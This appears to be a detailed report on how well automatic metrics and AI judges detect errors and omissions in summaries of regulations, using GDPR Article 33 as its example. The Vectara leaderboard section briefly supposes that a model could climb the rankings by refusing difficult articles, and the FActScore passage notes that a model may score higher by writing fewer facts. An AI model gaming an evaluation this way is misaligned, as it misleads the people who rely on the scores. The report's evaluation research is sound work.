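Suppose a summary says that a controller must notify the authority "within 72 hours of the breach". One question might be "Within 72 hours of what must the controller notify the authority?" The answer from the summary is "the breach", while the answer from Article 33 is "having become aware of it". The mismatch correctly lowers the score.

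If the summary says that the controller "may" notify, the questions will be about the controller, the authority and the 72 hours, and all the answers will match. No question will be about "may", because it is neither a name nor a noun.

QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary contains the answers. In principle, this lets it find omissions, which QAGS and the entailment metrics cannot do. A question such as "What must accompany a late notification?" has no answer in a summary that omits the reasons for delay. But the method depends on a model generating that question, out of the many that a long regulation could prompt, and rating it as important.

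Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors in a summary. They also cite earlier work in which question-answering metrics could not locate errors within a summary. Today's language models can ask and answer questions in a single prompt, so there is little reason to chain separate models together, as older metrics did.

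### Scoring a summary of a long document

Most of these models accept only a limited amount of text, and the crudest solution is to cut off the end of the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested low-compute hallucination detectors and found that entailment models missed summaries with a single altered fact when the evidence was in the part that had been cut. Checking each sentence against every chunk of the source worked better but took about twenty times as much computation.

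A common compromise is to retrieve only the relevant parts. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, set out the steps:

1. Split the summary and the source into sentences and compute an embedding for each.
2. For each summary sentence, retrieve the K source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. Add the w sentences before and after each one, which makes K snippets.
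4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
5. Average those scores over all the sentences in the summary.

A metric M compares each summary sentence s with its snippets d₁ to d_K. The sentence's score is the highest of the K results, score(s) = max M(s, d_k), and the summary's score is the mean of its sentences' scores.

Taking the highest score is reasonable for a simple fact, since one good piece of evidence is enough, but it works badly for rules with exceptions elsewhere. In a rule invented by Chung and colleagues, firms must delete controlled records within 24 hours, but a separate provision exempts records kept for audits. If a summary reads "Firms must delete all controlled records within 24 hours," the search finds the 24-hour rule and the sentence scores perhaps 0.97 against it, even though it ignores the exemption.

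If the exemption is forty articles away and uses different words, the search may never retrieve it. A larger w doesn't help, because it adds only neighbouring sentences. Even if the exemption is among the K snippets and the sentence scores 0.05 against it, the program discards the 0.05 and keeps the 0.97, so the contradiction that a lawyer would look for has no effect on the result. The error in a summary of Article 33 that says "every controller" goes undetected in the same way, because the exclusion for household activity is in Article 2.

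Averaging then hides errors that the earlier steps found. Suppose nineteen of a summary's twenty sentences score 0.95 and one, which misstates the deadline, scores 0.10. The average is (19 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 20, or about 0.91, so a firm that accepted anything above 0.90 would accept this summary.

The firm could look at the lowest score instead, but false alarms would then add up across sentences. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, about 64% of entirely correct twenty-sentence summaries will have at least one flag. A reviewer can manage these false alarms by reading only the flagged sentences, but the lowest score would be useless as a pass mark for whole summaries.

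### Harmless edits to human rights summaries

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether scores stay the same when a summary's wording changes but its meaning does not. They started with human-written summaries, including 351 that summarize European Court of Human Rights judgments. These judgments average 386 sentences, and their summaries about four. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each summary in seven ways. It paraphrased, simplified or shortened the text, replaced words with synonyms, used a narrower vocabulary, introduced logically equivalent negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

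The team scored every version with SummaC's two variants, AlignScore, MiniCheck, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore estimates how likely a language model is to generate the summary from the source, and UniEval scores the summary using a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The table gives average scores on the human rights judgments for five of the seven edits.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negations | Source sentence added |
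| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

AlignScore's drop from 0.52 to 0.38 on paraphrases looks like a false alarm. A cutoff of 0.5 would pass the average original but fail the average paraphrase. The legal summaries were the least stable overall of the three collections, and the other two covered science fiction stories and computer science papers.

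The steepest falls, for MiniCheck and UniEval on negations, are harder to interpret. Mujahid and colleagues checked their edits with a separate entailment model, which flagged 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original, compared with 0.4% for paraphrases. They argue that this is expected when a rewrite spreads negations across sentences. But in one of their examples, from the science collection, a statement that certain programs learn from observations was changed to say that the programs "do not learn from observations". A metric should penalise that error, and some of the fall on legal summaries is probably justified too.

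Ramprasad and Wallace found the same weakness in MiniCheck and UniEval on shorter texts, where simple negative rephrasings often lowered the score. This could matter for Article 33, which uses both "unless" and "unlikely". A summary that carefully restates the double negative may score worse than one that shortens it to "notify if a risk is likely", which the article also supports. Nobody seems to have tested these two versions against each other.

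In the simplified summaries, by contrast, a small change in who did what can evidently go undetected by both the entailment check on the edits and the metrics under test. One original describes a Greek case in which a minister decided on the basis of "a draft ministerial decision following the Board's proposal". In the simplified version, the decision was "based on a draft from the Board", which changes who wrote the draft. The entailment check flagged only 0.2% of simplified legal sentences, and every metric except BARTScore gave the simplified summaries a higher average score than the originals.

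Scores also depend on the settings. As the setting w rose from 0 to 2, AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, so a fixed cutoff would give different results for the same text. Scores fell for legal statements that overlapped in meaning with much of the judgment, and such broad statements are common in summaries of regulations. But the study had no human ratings of faithfulness for its long documents, so it is mainly evidence that the scores are unstable and doesn't show how many real errors each metric misses.

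### Planted and corrected errors

Missed errors are easier to measure when researchers know where the errors are. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to add one small error to each of a set of correct or nearly correct news summaries, which gave 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. They then compared each metric's scores within each pair, using the news article as the reference for metrics that need one.

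The next table covers the 693 pairs for which the team specified the type of error. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the version with the planted error scored lower, as it should. QAFactEval is a later question-answering metric.

| Planted error | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | SummaC | QuestEval | QAFactEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong action, drawn from the article | 51.7 | 81.0 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
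| Wrong action, not in the article | 63.2 | 88.2 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Wrong time or place, drawn from the article | 51.2 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Wrong time or place, not in the article | 79.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| Wrong pronoun or reference | 72.5 | 82.7 | 46.9 | 82.7 | 70.4 |
| All types | 67.2 | 81.4 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 84.0 |

Most metrics did worse when the wrong detail came from elsewhere in the source article. This is a problem for summaries of regulations, because the most likely wrong details are already in the text. Article 33 contains both "controller" and "processor", and a summary could wrongly start the 72 hours at the breach, rather than when the controller becomes aware of it, using only words from Article 33. SummaC detected fewer than half of the wrong pronouns and references, so it could easily miss an error in which "it must notify" refers to the wrong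 company.

These percentages also overstate how well the metrics would work in practice. A compliance officer has one summary and no corrected version to compare it with, so the metric has to separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones across different texts. Ma and colleagues measured this with ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. QAFactEval reached 71.5%, QuestEval 62.0%, SummaC 55.9%, BERTScore 55.0% and ROUGE-2 53.2%.

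The planted errors were probably harder to find than typical model errors of the time, since most of the metrics had scored between 70% and 84% on an earlier set of model-written news summaries. *BUMP* also has no category for a dropped exception or a weakened duty. Its closest category to replacing "must" with "may" is a wrong action, but the workers created those errors by changing what footballers and police officers did, which is a bigger change than swapping a modal verb.

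Ramprasad and Wallace instead took language-model summaries in which people had found errors, and compared their scores with those of versions the same people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version clearly higher. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise, and QuestEval's did not rise meaningfully. Scores from AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval did rise, but adding a random sentence from the source, which corrects nothing, often raised them by as much or more.

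Appending meaningless phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries also raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In one hand-picked case, AlignScore rated a sentence about the release of a games console at 0.33, but adding a sentence that said the summary matched the document raised the score to 0.76. Summaries of regulations are full of phrases like "the Regulation provides that", which might inflate scores in the same way, though the study did not test legal text.

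They also trained a simple classifier to predict human judgements from surface features such as word overlap. Every metric did much worse on cases where those features pointed to the wrong answer. A summary of Article 33 that copies the official wording but omits "where feasible" is plausibly one of these hard cases, because almost all of its surface features suggest that it is faithful. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as an AI judge, was least affected by harmless edits and filler.

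*SAUCE* (2026) tested summaries of a Spanish telephone conversation, generated from transcripts with increasing numbers of transcription and translation errors. SummaC's scores did not fall consistently as the errors accumulated. *SAUCE* scores faithfulness and coverage separately, and its coverage score fell steadily. With worse transcripts, the summaries became more general. They were still accurate but had lost details and the connections between facts. A single faithfulness score rewards this kind of vagueness, which also occurs in summaries of regulations, such as one saying that "controllers have certain notification duties". One conversation proves little about how often this happens.

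### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known public use of such a metric is the Hallucination Leaderboard, which Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara relaunched it in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles in place of the original 1,000. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long.

Each model is asked to summarise each article using only the information given, in no more than 20% of the article's length. HHEM then scores the summaries, and the model's hallucination rate is the percentage that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards the rate, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so readers can see when a model may have improved its position by declining difficult articles.

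At the relaunch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles, and generally for longer ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these as their makers' top models. Vectara keeps updating the leaderboard, most recently on 11 May 2026 according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project.

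A low rate does not mean that a model's summaries are complete. HHEM checks whether the article supports the summary, and nothing on the board measures how much of the article the summary covers. Article 33 has about 270 words, so the length limit would be 54 words. A model could write "Controllers have duties to notify a supervisory authority of personal data breaches" and pass. A summary that also included the exception, the reasons for delay and the duty to keep records would have more chances of containing a mistake. The board lists average summary length, which may reveal that a model writes very little but not what it leaves out. RePASs, a metric for answers about regulations, is meant to fill this gap by also scoring how many obligations a text covers.

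The rate also counts a summary with one wrong date the same as one that reverses a prohibition, provided both score below 0.5. An error in one clause of a long, otherwise accurate summary may not bring the score below 0.5.

Vectara's own researchers have shown that HHEM can be unreliable on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people annotate 660 summaries by ten models. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries it catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, the three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7%.

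The team deliberately picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so these figures don't measure performance on easy cases. Most of the passages were also short, roughly 100 to 400 words. The human annotators found the work hard too, and in the first round, before they discussed their answers, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They had a separate label for "benign" additions, which the passage doesn't support but general knowledge does. Naming the Irish regulator in a guide for Irish dentists would be an example.

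Although the detectors performed poorly, the human annotations ranked the ten models in much the same order as the leaderboard did. A detector that often misjudges individual summaries can still rank models sensibly over a large collection if its mistakes affect all the models about equally. The leaderboard may therefore help a firm choose a model, but a passing HHEM score is weak evidence that a particular summary of Article 33 is right.

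Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by inviting readers to get in touch about both. It has also been open about the detector's limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives those limits as the reason for building an AI judge called FaithJudge. Outsiders can't easily check the leaderboard's rankings, because the articles are kept private to prevent developers from training models on them, and the leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version. Vectara released an open version with its *HHEM 2.1*, but DEV.co warns that it may give different results.

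## AI judges and the problem of missing content

Many teams now check summaries with an AI judge instead of a specially trained detector such as HHEM. The judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the source and the summary. It can explain the faults it finds, but most judges check what a summary contains, so they tend to miss what it leaves out.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

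The judge usually splits the summary into short claims and checks each one against the source. The summary's score is the fraction of claims that the source supports. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, still uses this formula. Its instructions let the judge use general knowledge as well as the source, so a true claim could pass even if the source does not support it.

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper on a set of language models for finance, includes a typical prompt for an AI judge. It has the judge break an answer into claims of at most 120 characters and label each one supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. An answer gets the top mark if more than 90% of its claims are supported, so this method can hide a single error, as averaging does.

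In *FActScore*, an influential early version of this method, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models to write short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. They split the text into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's atomic facts.

The score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the parts of the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. They suit biographies better than regulations. The exception in Article 33, for example, matters more than the contact point in the notification, and an exception works by overriding another part of the source.

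Splitting a text into claims can also remove a qualification. The first sentence of Article 33 has about 370 characters, three times the character limit in the finance prompt, so a judge would probably have to divide even a faithful paraphrase of it. One resulting claim might be "The controller must notify the authority of a personal data breach." The judge will probably pass this claim, because the article contains almost the same words. A summary that left out the exception would produce the same claim, which would also pass.

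Tamber and colleagues made judges more accurate by giving them examples. Their judge, FaithJudge, receives other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported passages. On FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article, it assessed each summary using the other nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. FaithJudge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked as containing unwanted errors. Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which uses FaithJudge for a public leaderboard.

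A firm that summarises the same rules for different audiences could collect such examples, but it would have none for a new regulation. The examples also cover only unsupported or contradictory content. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying part of the article.

### Why omissions escape

Suppose a summary of Article 33 makes eight correct claims, including that the controller must document every breach. It scores 8 out of 8. If someone deletes that claim, the summary scores 7 out of 7, because the judge has no claim about documentation to check. Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore measures precision, not recall, and that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts.

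Asking the judge whether anything is missing may not solve the problem, because models are surprisingly bad at this task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and a simple program could have found every gap by comparing the two versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2%, but no model exceeded 40.0% on code.

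Three of the models also looked for lines that the team had added to the poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, and their scores for finding omissions were on average 56.9% lower. The added lines may explain part of this difference, because they came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a program, unlike a subtly altered clause in a legal summary.

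Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its input to each other. A deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, and it offers no practical fix, because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

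These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at comparing two copies. But checking a summary is a different task, because a summary leaves out most of its source and the judge has to decide which omissions matter.

### A test on clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues, who also ran the census of AI scribes, tested judges on omissions of this kind. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had one note that contained every fact on a list from the consultation, and a copy of that note with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in 202. The main results cover 495 pairs, leaving out five whose consultations the team had used to develop a prompt.

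The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers used either a single answer from the judge or eight answers combined.

The first measure was paired discrimination, or how often the judge scores the flawed note below the complete version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

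Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because someone checking a summary has no complete version to compare it with. The team therefore also measured how often a judge flags a flawed note seen by itself (single-note detection) and how often it flags a complete one (a false alarm). The design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be chance. The two designs that gave yes-or-no answers and asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete ones.

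The results depend partly on the model. The main judge came from the GPT family. A Gemini model, tested with two of the designs, scored about 0.95 on additions and alterations and 0.55 or 0.68 on omissions, depending on the design, so the gap remained. But with one of those designs, it flagged about 20% of the notes that had omissions, with false alarms below 4%.

People may not share AI judges' difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they found omissions about as often as objective errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

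### Remedies that did not fix it

Rewording the prompt helped a little. One judge's instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions raised false alarms on 12.1% of complete notes, above the 10% maximum the team considered usable.

Three changes together raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63: asking the judge about completeness, using a score, and combining eight answers. Combining answers helped least.

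The team also tried GEPA, a program that uses a language model to analyze a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt. One rewritten prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new notes. Another gained only 0.4 points on new notes.

All these judges had to answer without first reasoning at length, which keeps costs down, but firms can let current models reason for longer. Allowing more reasoning raised one plain judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved the detection of additions and alterations, so the gap between those and omissions did not close.

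### Listing the facts first

What helped most was to stop asking an open question. "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for, whereas a presence check asks whether one named fact or condition appears. Fox and colleagues' pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Further checks remove weak or duplicate facts and grade the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
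3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The single-call version does the listing and checking in one answer. GEPA wrote this version's prompt during an early search, but the prompt worked well only once the judge had room to reason. The team flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

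| Method | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support only, yes or no, one answer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight answers | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call found more omissions than the pipeline and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents. But it gives only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to look for. Even the single call missed 63% of the notes with omissions, and 41% of those with a critical one.

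The pipeline did worst on additions and alterations, because an invented fact does not remove any fact from the list. A firm using it would still need a separate check for unsupported claims.

How the program combines the answers also matters. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed ones 92.9%, so a single missing fact hardly changed the average. In a smaller test, the rule about critical facts flagged 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a pass mark based on the average flagged 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

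Asking a separate question about each fact helped more than giving the judge the list. In the same smaller test, the list raised a plain judge's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked the separate questions, reached 0.79.

Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline and work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The pipeline resembles the way they built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, a simpler method with different prompts also told paired notes apart well when it checked facts one by one. The team released its data and prompts, so others can repeat the work. A physician, who was one of the authors but did not know which verdict was which, sided with the pipeline in all ten selected cases where it disagreed with the best plain judge.

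The methods also need recalibrating before anyone uses them on real documents. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single call flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the census had found no error. With a new threshold, these rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A firm would have to set the threshold using its own summaries, and the share of correct warnings would also depend on how common omissions were.

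### Facts that appear somewhere else

Both methods almost always miss a fact that is omitted from its proper place in a note but stated elsewhere. For example, a note might leave an examination finding out of the examination section but mention it in the diagnosis. Of the 57 such notes in the test, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four. A presence check tests only whether the fact appears somewhere in the note, so it doesn't detect that the fact is missing from the right section.

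Arguably these notes don't omit the fact, because someone who reads the whole note will find it. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a reader who went straight to the relevant section would miss it. A long guide to the GDPR could have the same fault if its chapter on Article 33 omitted the low-risk exception but its glossary mentioned it. An incident manager would probably read only the chapter. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

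### Human summaries as a flawed standard

A team could avoid listing facts by comparing each AI summary with one written by an expert. Fox and colleagues rejected this approach because they had found discrepancies between clinicians' reference notes and the transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Some notes also stated a doctor's tentative opinion as a definite diagnosis, much as a summary might drop "unlikely" from Article 33.

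These counts come from a strict AI auditor, and the clinicians in one collection deliberately wrote short notes, so a missing detail is not always a mistake. But if researchers treat such a note as the correct answer, an AI summary loses marks for keeping a fact the clinician left out and, as with agency abstracts, loses none for repeating an omission.

A reference summary can also mislead an AI judge that has the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what they showed to AI judges. When a judge of news summaries received the original article, more of its complaints pointed to real errors, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. An article can have many correct summaries, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

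The official text of a regulation can serve as the standard. A lawyer can list what a summary must contain, or software can extract the obligations for a lawyer to review. The firm can reuse the list until the law changes.

### Five presence checks for Article 33

The table applies five presence checks to two summaries from the start of this report. The short one is the sentence telling organisations to report every data breach within 72 hours, and the longer one is the AI-generated summary on DATUREX's website.

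| Does the summary include this? | Short summary | DATUREX summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk | No | Yes |
| The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach | No | Yes |
| The controller must notify without undue delay | No | Yes |
| The controller must give reasons if it notifies after 72 hours | No | No |
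| The controller must document every breach, including those it need not report | No | No |

A judge that checks each claim separately could give the DATUREX summary full marks, because the article supports every claim in the summary. The last two checks find the two omissions that matter to an incident manager.

Each check has to specify who holds the duty and how binding it is. A check such as "Does the summary mention documentation?" would pass a summary containing "Controllers may document breaches", which makes a duty look optional. The judge should also quote the words it relies on, so a reviewer can see whether they contain the whole condition.

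The five checks are for a controller's incident manager. A processor's employee would need a check about telling the controller, and a company with offices in several countries would need one about which authority to notify. But adding a check for every detail would not help. In the clinical study, the simpler method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all, so it flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

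Someone therefore has to decide which facts are critical, and a firm should write down the criteria. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of clinical details without written criteria, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With written criteria, agreement reached 0.66, although this was a different pair of models grading a larger set.

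The claim-by-claim check is still needed alongside presence checks, because a summary could pass all five and still include a requirement that controllers notify the police, which Article 33 does not impose.

### Evidence from legal texts

The closest legal evidence comes from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tested 13 models on Korean court decisions. In one task, the models received a decision and a summary of it, which they had to accept or reject. Some summaries contained invented content, while others omitted something legally important. On average, the models were right 86.3% of the time in the test of invented content but only 60.0% in the test of omissions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% in either test.

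In one example, Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The summary left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

The benchmark measures how well models judge summaries, not how often they omit content when writing them. Its sample prompts ask whether a summary is accurate or appropriate, but not whether it is complete, so a model that accepted a correct but incomplete summary may have been answering the question as written. The summary tests had only 55 statements for each type of error, and many of the models were small. Some of the benchmark's authors work for KT, a Korean telecoms company whose model scored highest on omissions across all the tasks.

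*TriBench-Ko* suggests that judges also miss omissions in legal text, but it did not test regulations or presence checks. Regulations may be easier to check than consultations because the text is clean and a lawyer can prepare the list of facts, but they may also be harder because a fact on the list can depend on a definition or exception in another article.

When Kumar and colleagues had three AI judges check claims against documents, providing the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it. The study was not designed to measure omissions, and none of its seven datasets consists of regulations. All three researchers work for a company, Hosho, and they report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance.

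Feedback from a judge without the right material can also make a text worse. In one test, models revised their answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the original instructions. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling them to revise without any advice raised it to 87%. A firm that uses a judge's feedback to rewrite a summary should therefore give the judge the regulation as well.

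Kumar and colleagues also found that judges needed little of the source to find errors in what a text contained. With only the 11% most relevant to the claims, they kept 98% of the recall they had with the full source. A firm might save money by giving the judge only the passages closest to the summary, but it would risk missing omissions. If a summary does not mention record-keeping, a search for passages that resemble it may never retrieve Article 33(5), so the list of presence checks has to come from the whole regulation.

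## Metrics that compare obligations and exceptions

A lawyer can write presence checks for Article 33 by hand, but the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a free zone with its own regulator, run to about 640,000 words. In *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used those rules to develop the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs), a metric that finds the obligations automatically and checks how many of them an answer covers. They designed it for answers to compliance questions, but it needs only a text and its source, so it could score a summary too.

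### How RePASs works

The program splits the answer and the source into sentences and calculates three numbers:

1. **Support (E).** An entailment model estimates how strongly each source sentence supports each answer sentence. The program keeps the highest result for each answer sentence and averages them.
2. **Contradiction (C).** The program does the same with the probability that a source sentence contradicts the answer sentence.
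3. **Obligation coverage (O).** A classifier picks out the source sentences that contain obligations. An obligation counts as covered if at least one answer sentence entails it with a probability above 0.7. O is the share of obligations covered.

The final score is (E − C + O + 1) ÷ 3. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps it between 0 and 1.

Suppose a summary has a support score of 0.95, a contradiction score of 0.05 and coverage of 0.50. Its RePASs is (0.95 − 0.05 + 0.50 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.80, which seems high for a text that omits half the obligations. If it omitted all of them, with the other scores unchanged, it would still score 0.63.

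Gokhan and colleagues scored answers written by the regulator's own experts at 0.81, almost the same as in this example, although the experts had covered every obligation. The answers' contradiction score of 0.33 lowered the result. The experts are unlikely to have contradicted their own rulebook so often, so the entailment model probably made mistakes. Because the program keeps the strongest contradiction it finds anywhere in the source, a correct statement of a general rule can lose marks when another sentence contains an exception.

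To build the obligation classifier, the team trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, on sentences from regulatory documents that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled as obligations or non-obligations. The classifier may therefore repeat any mistakes in those labels. It also ignores permissions, definitions and exceptions stated in separate sentences. A summary could omit Article 33(4), which lets a controller send information in phases, without lowering its coverage score.

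The 0.7 threshold applies to the model's confidence, not to the share of an obligation's conditions that a sentence keeps. An obligation that scores 0.69 counts as missing, and one that scores 0.71 counts as fully covered. An obligation also counts as covered only if a single answer sentence contains all of it. A plain-language guide might say "Controllers must notify the authority. They must do this without undue delay." Neither sentence alone entails the duty in Article 33(1), so a strict model would mark the duty as missing.

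### Testing entailment in both directions

The support score tests whether the source entails the answer, and coverage tests whether the answer entails the source's obligations. The paper's formulas put the source sentence first for both, so anyone rebuilding the metric should follow the written description rather than the formulas.

The coverage and support tests catch different errors. Article 33(1) requires controllers to notify the authority of a breach unless a risk is unlikely. "Controllers must notify the authority of every breach" omits that exception, but it still entails the article's narrower duty. If the sentence keeps the article's time limits, the coverage test will therefore count the duty as present. The support test should reject the sentence, because the article does not entail it.

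The table assumes a perfect entailment model and a summary with four sentences, each covering one of four obligations. It also assumes that the model finds no contradictions.

| Summary | Support | Coverage | RePASs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One exception dropped | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One "must" changed to "may" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| One obligation left out | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

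Coverage therefore detects the weakened and omitted duties that a one-way test misses. But each error lowers the score by only 0.08, and the score doesn't show which error the summary contains.

A stricter test could require the source and the summary to entail each other. It would catch every class of distortion but also reject almost every useful summary, because a text that leaves out any information cannot entail its source. The DATUREX summary of Article 33 would fail for omitting the approximate number of people affected, and the guide for Irish dentists would fail for omitting Article 55.

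RePASs avoids part of this problem by testing coverage only for obligations. However, it weights them all equally, and a strict model would still penalize a summary for omitting any detail of an obligation. A more practical approach is to test every summary sentence against the source, but test the source against the summary only for the points that the intended reader needs.

### A high score for copied text

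In RIRAG-2025, a competition based on the Abu Dhabi rules, teams built systems to answer 446 unseen questions. A group from the Athens University of Economics and Business produced one set of answers by using the metric's own classifier to find obligation sentences in the retrieved passages, then joining them together without adding any new text.

*Shared Task RIRAG-2025* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the official score for this entry as 0.947. That was well above the experts' score of 0.81, which the metric's developers had described as an indicative upper limit for an automated system. The Athens group's next-best entry scored 0.639, and the organisers' better GPT-4 system 0.455.

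Two teams scored even higher, at 0.973 and 0.971. The organisers list an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the winning team's methods, so that team may have copied passages too.

Copied text can be faithful, and a firm may reasonably prefer exact quotations to a paraphrase. But a list of copied obligations may not answer the question or save the reader any time, and it can mislead by omitting exceptions. For example, given Chung and colleagues' invented rules on deleting records, a system that extracts only obligations would probably copy the 24-hour deadline and leave out the exemption for audit records. This omission would not lower the coverage score, because the same classifier determines what the system copies and what the metric checks for.

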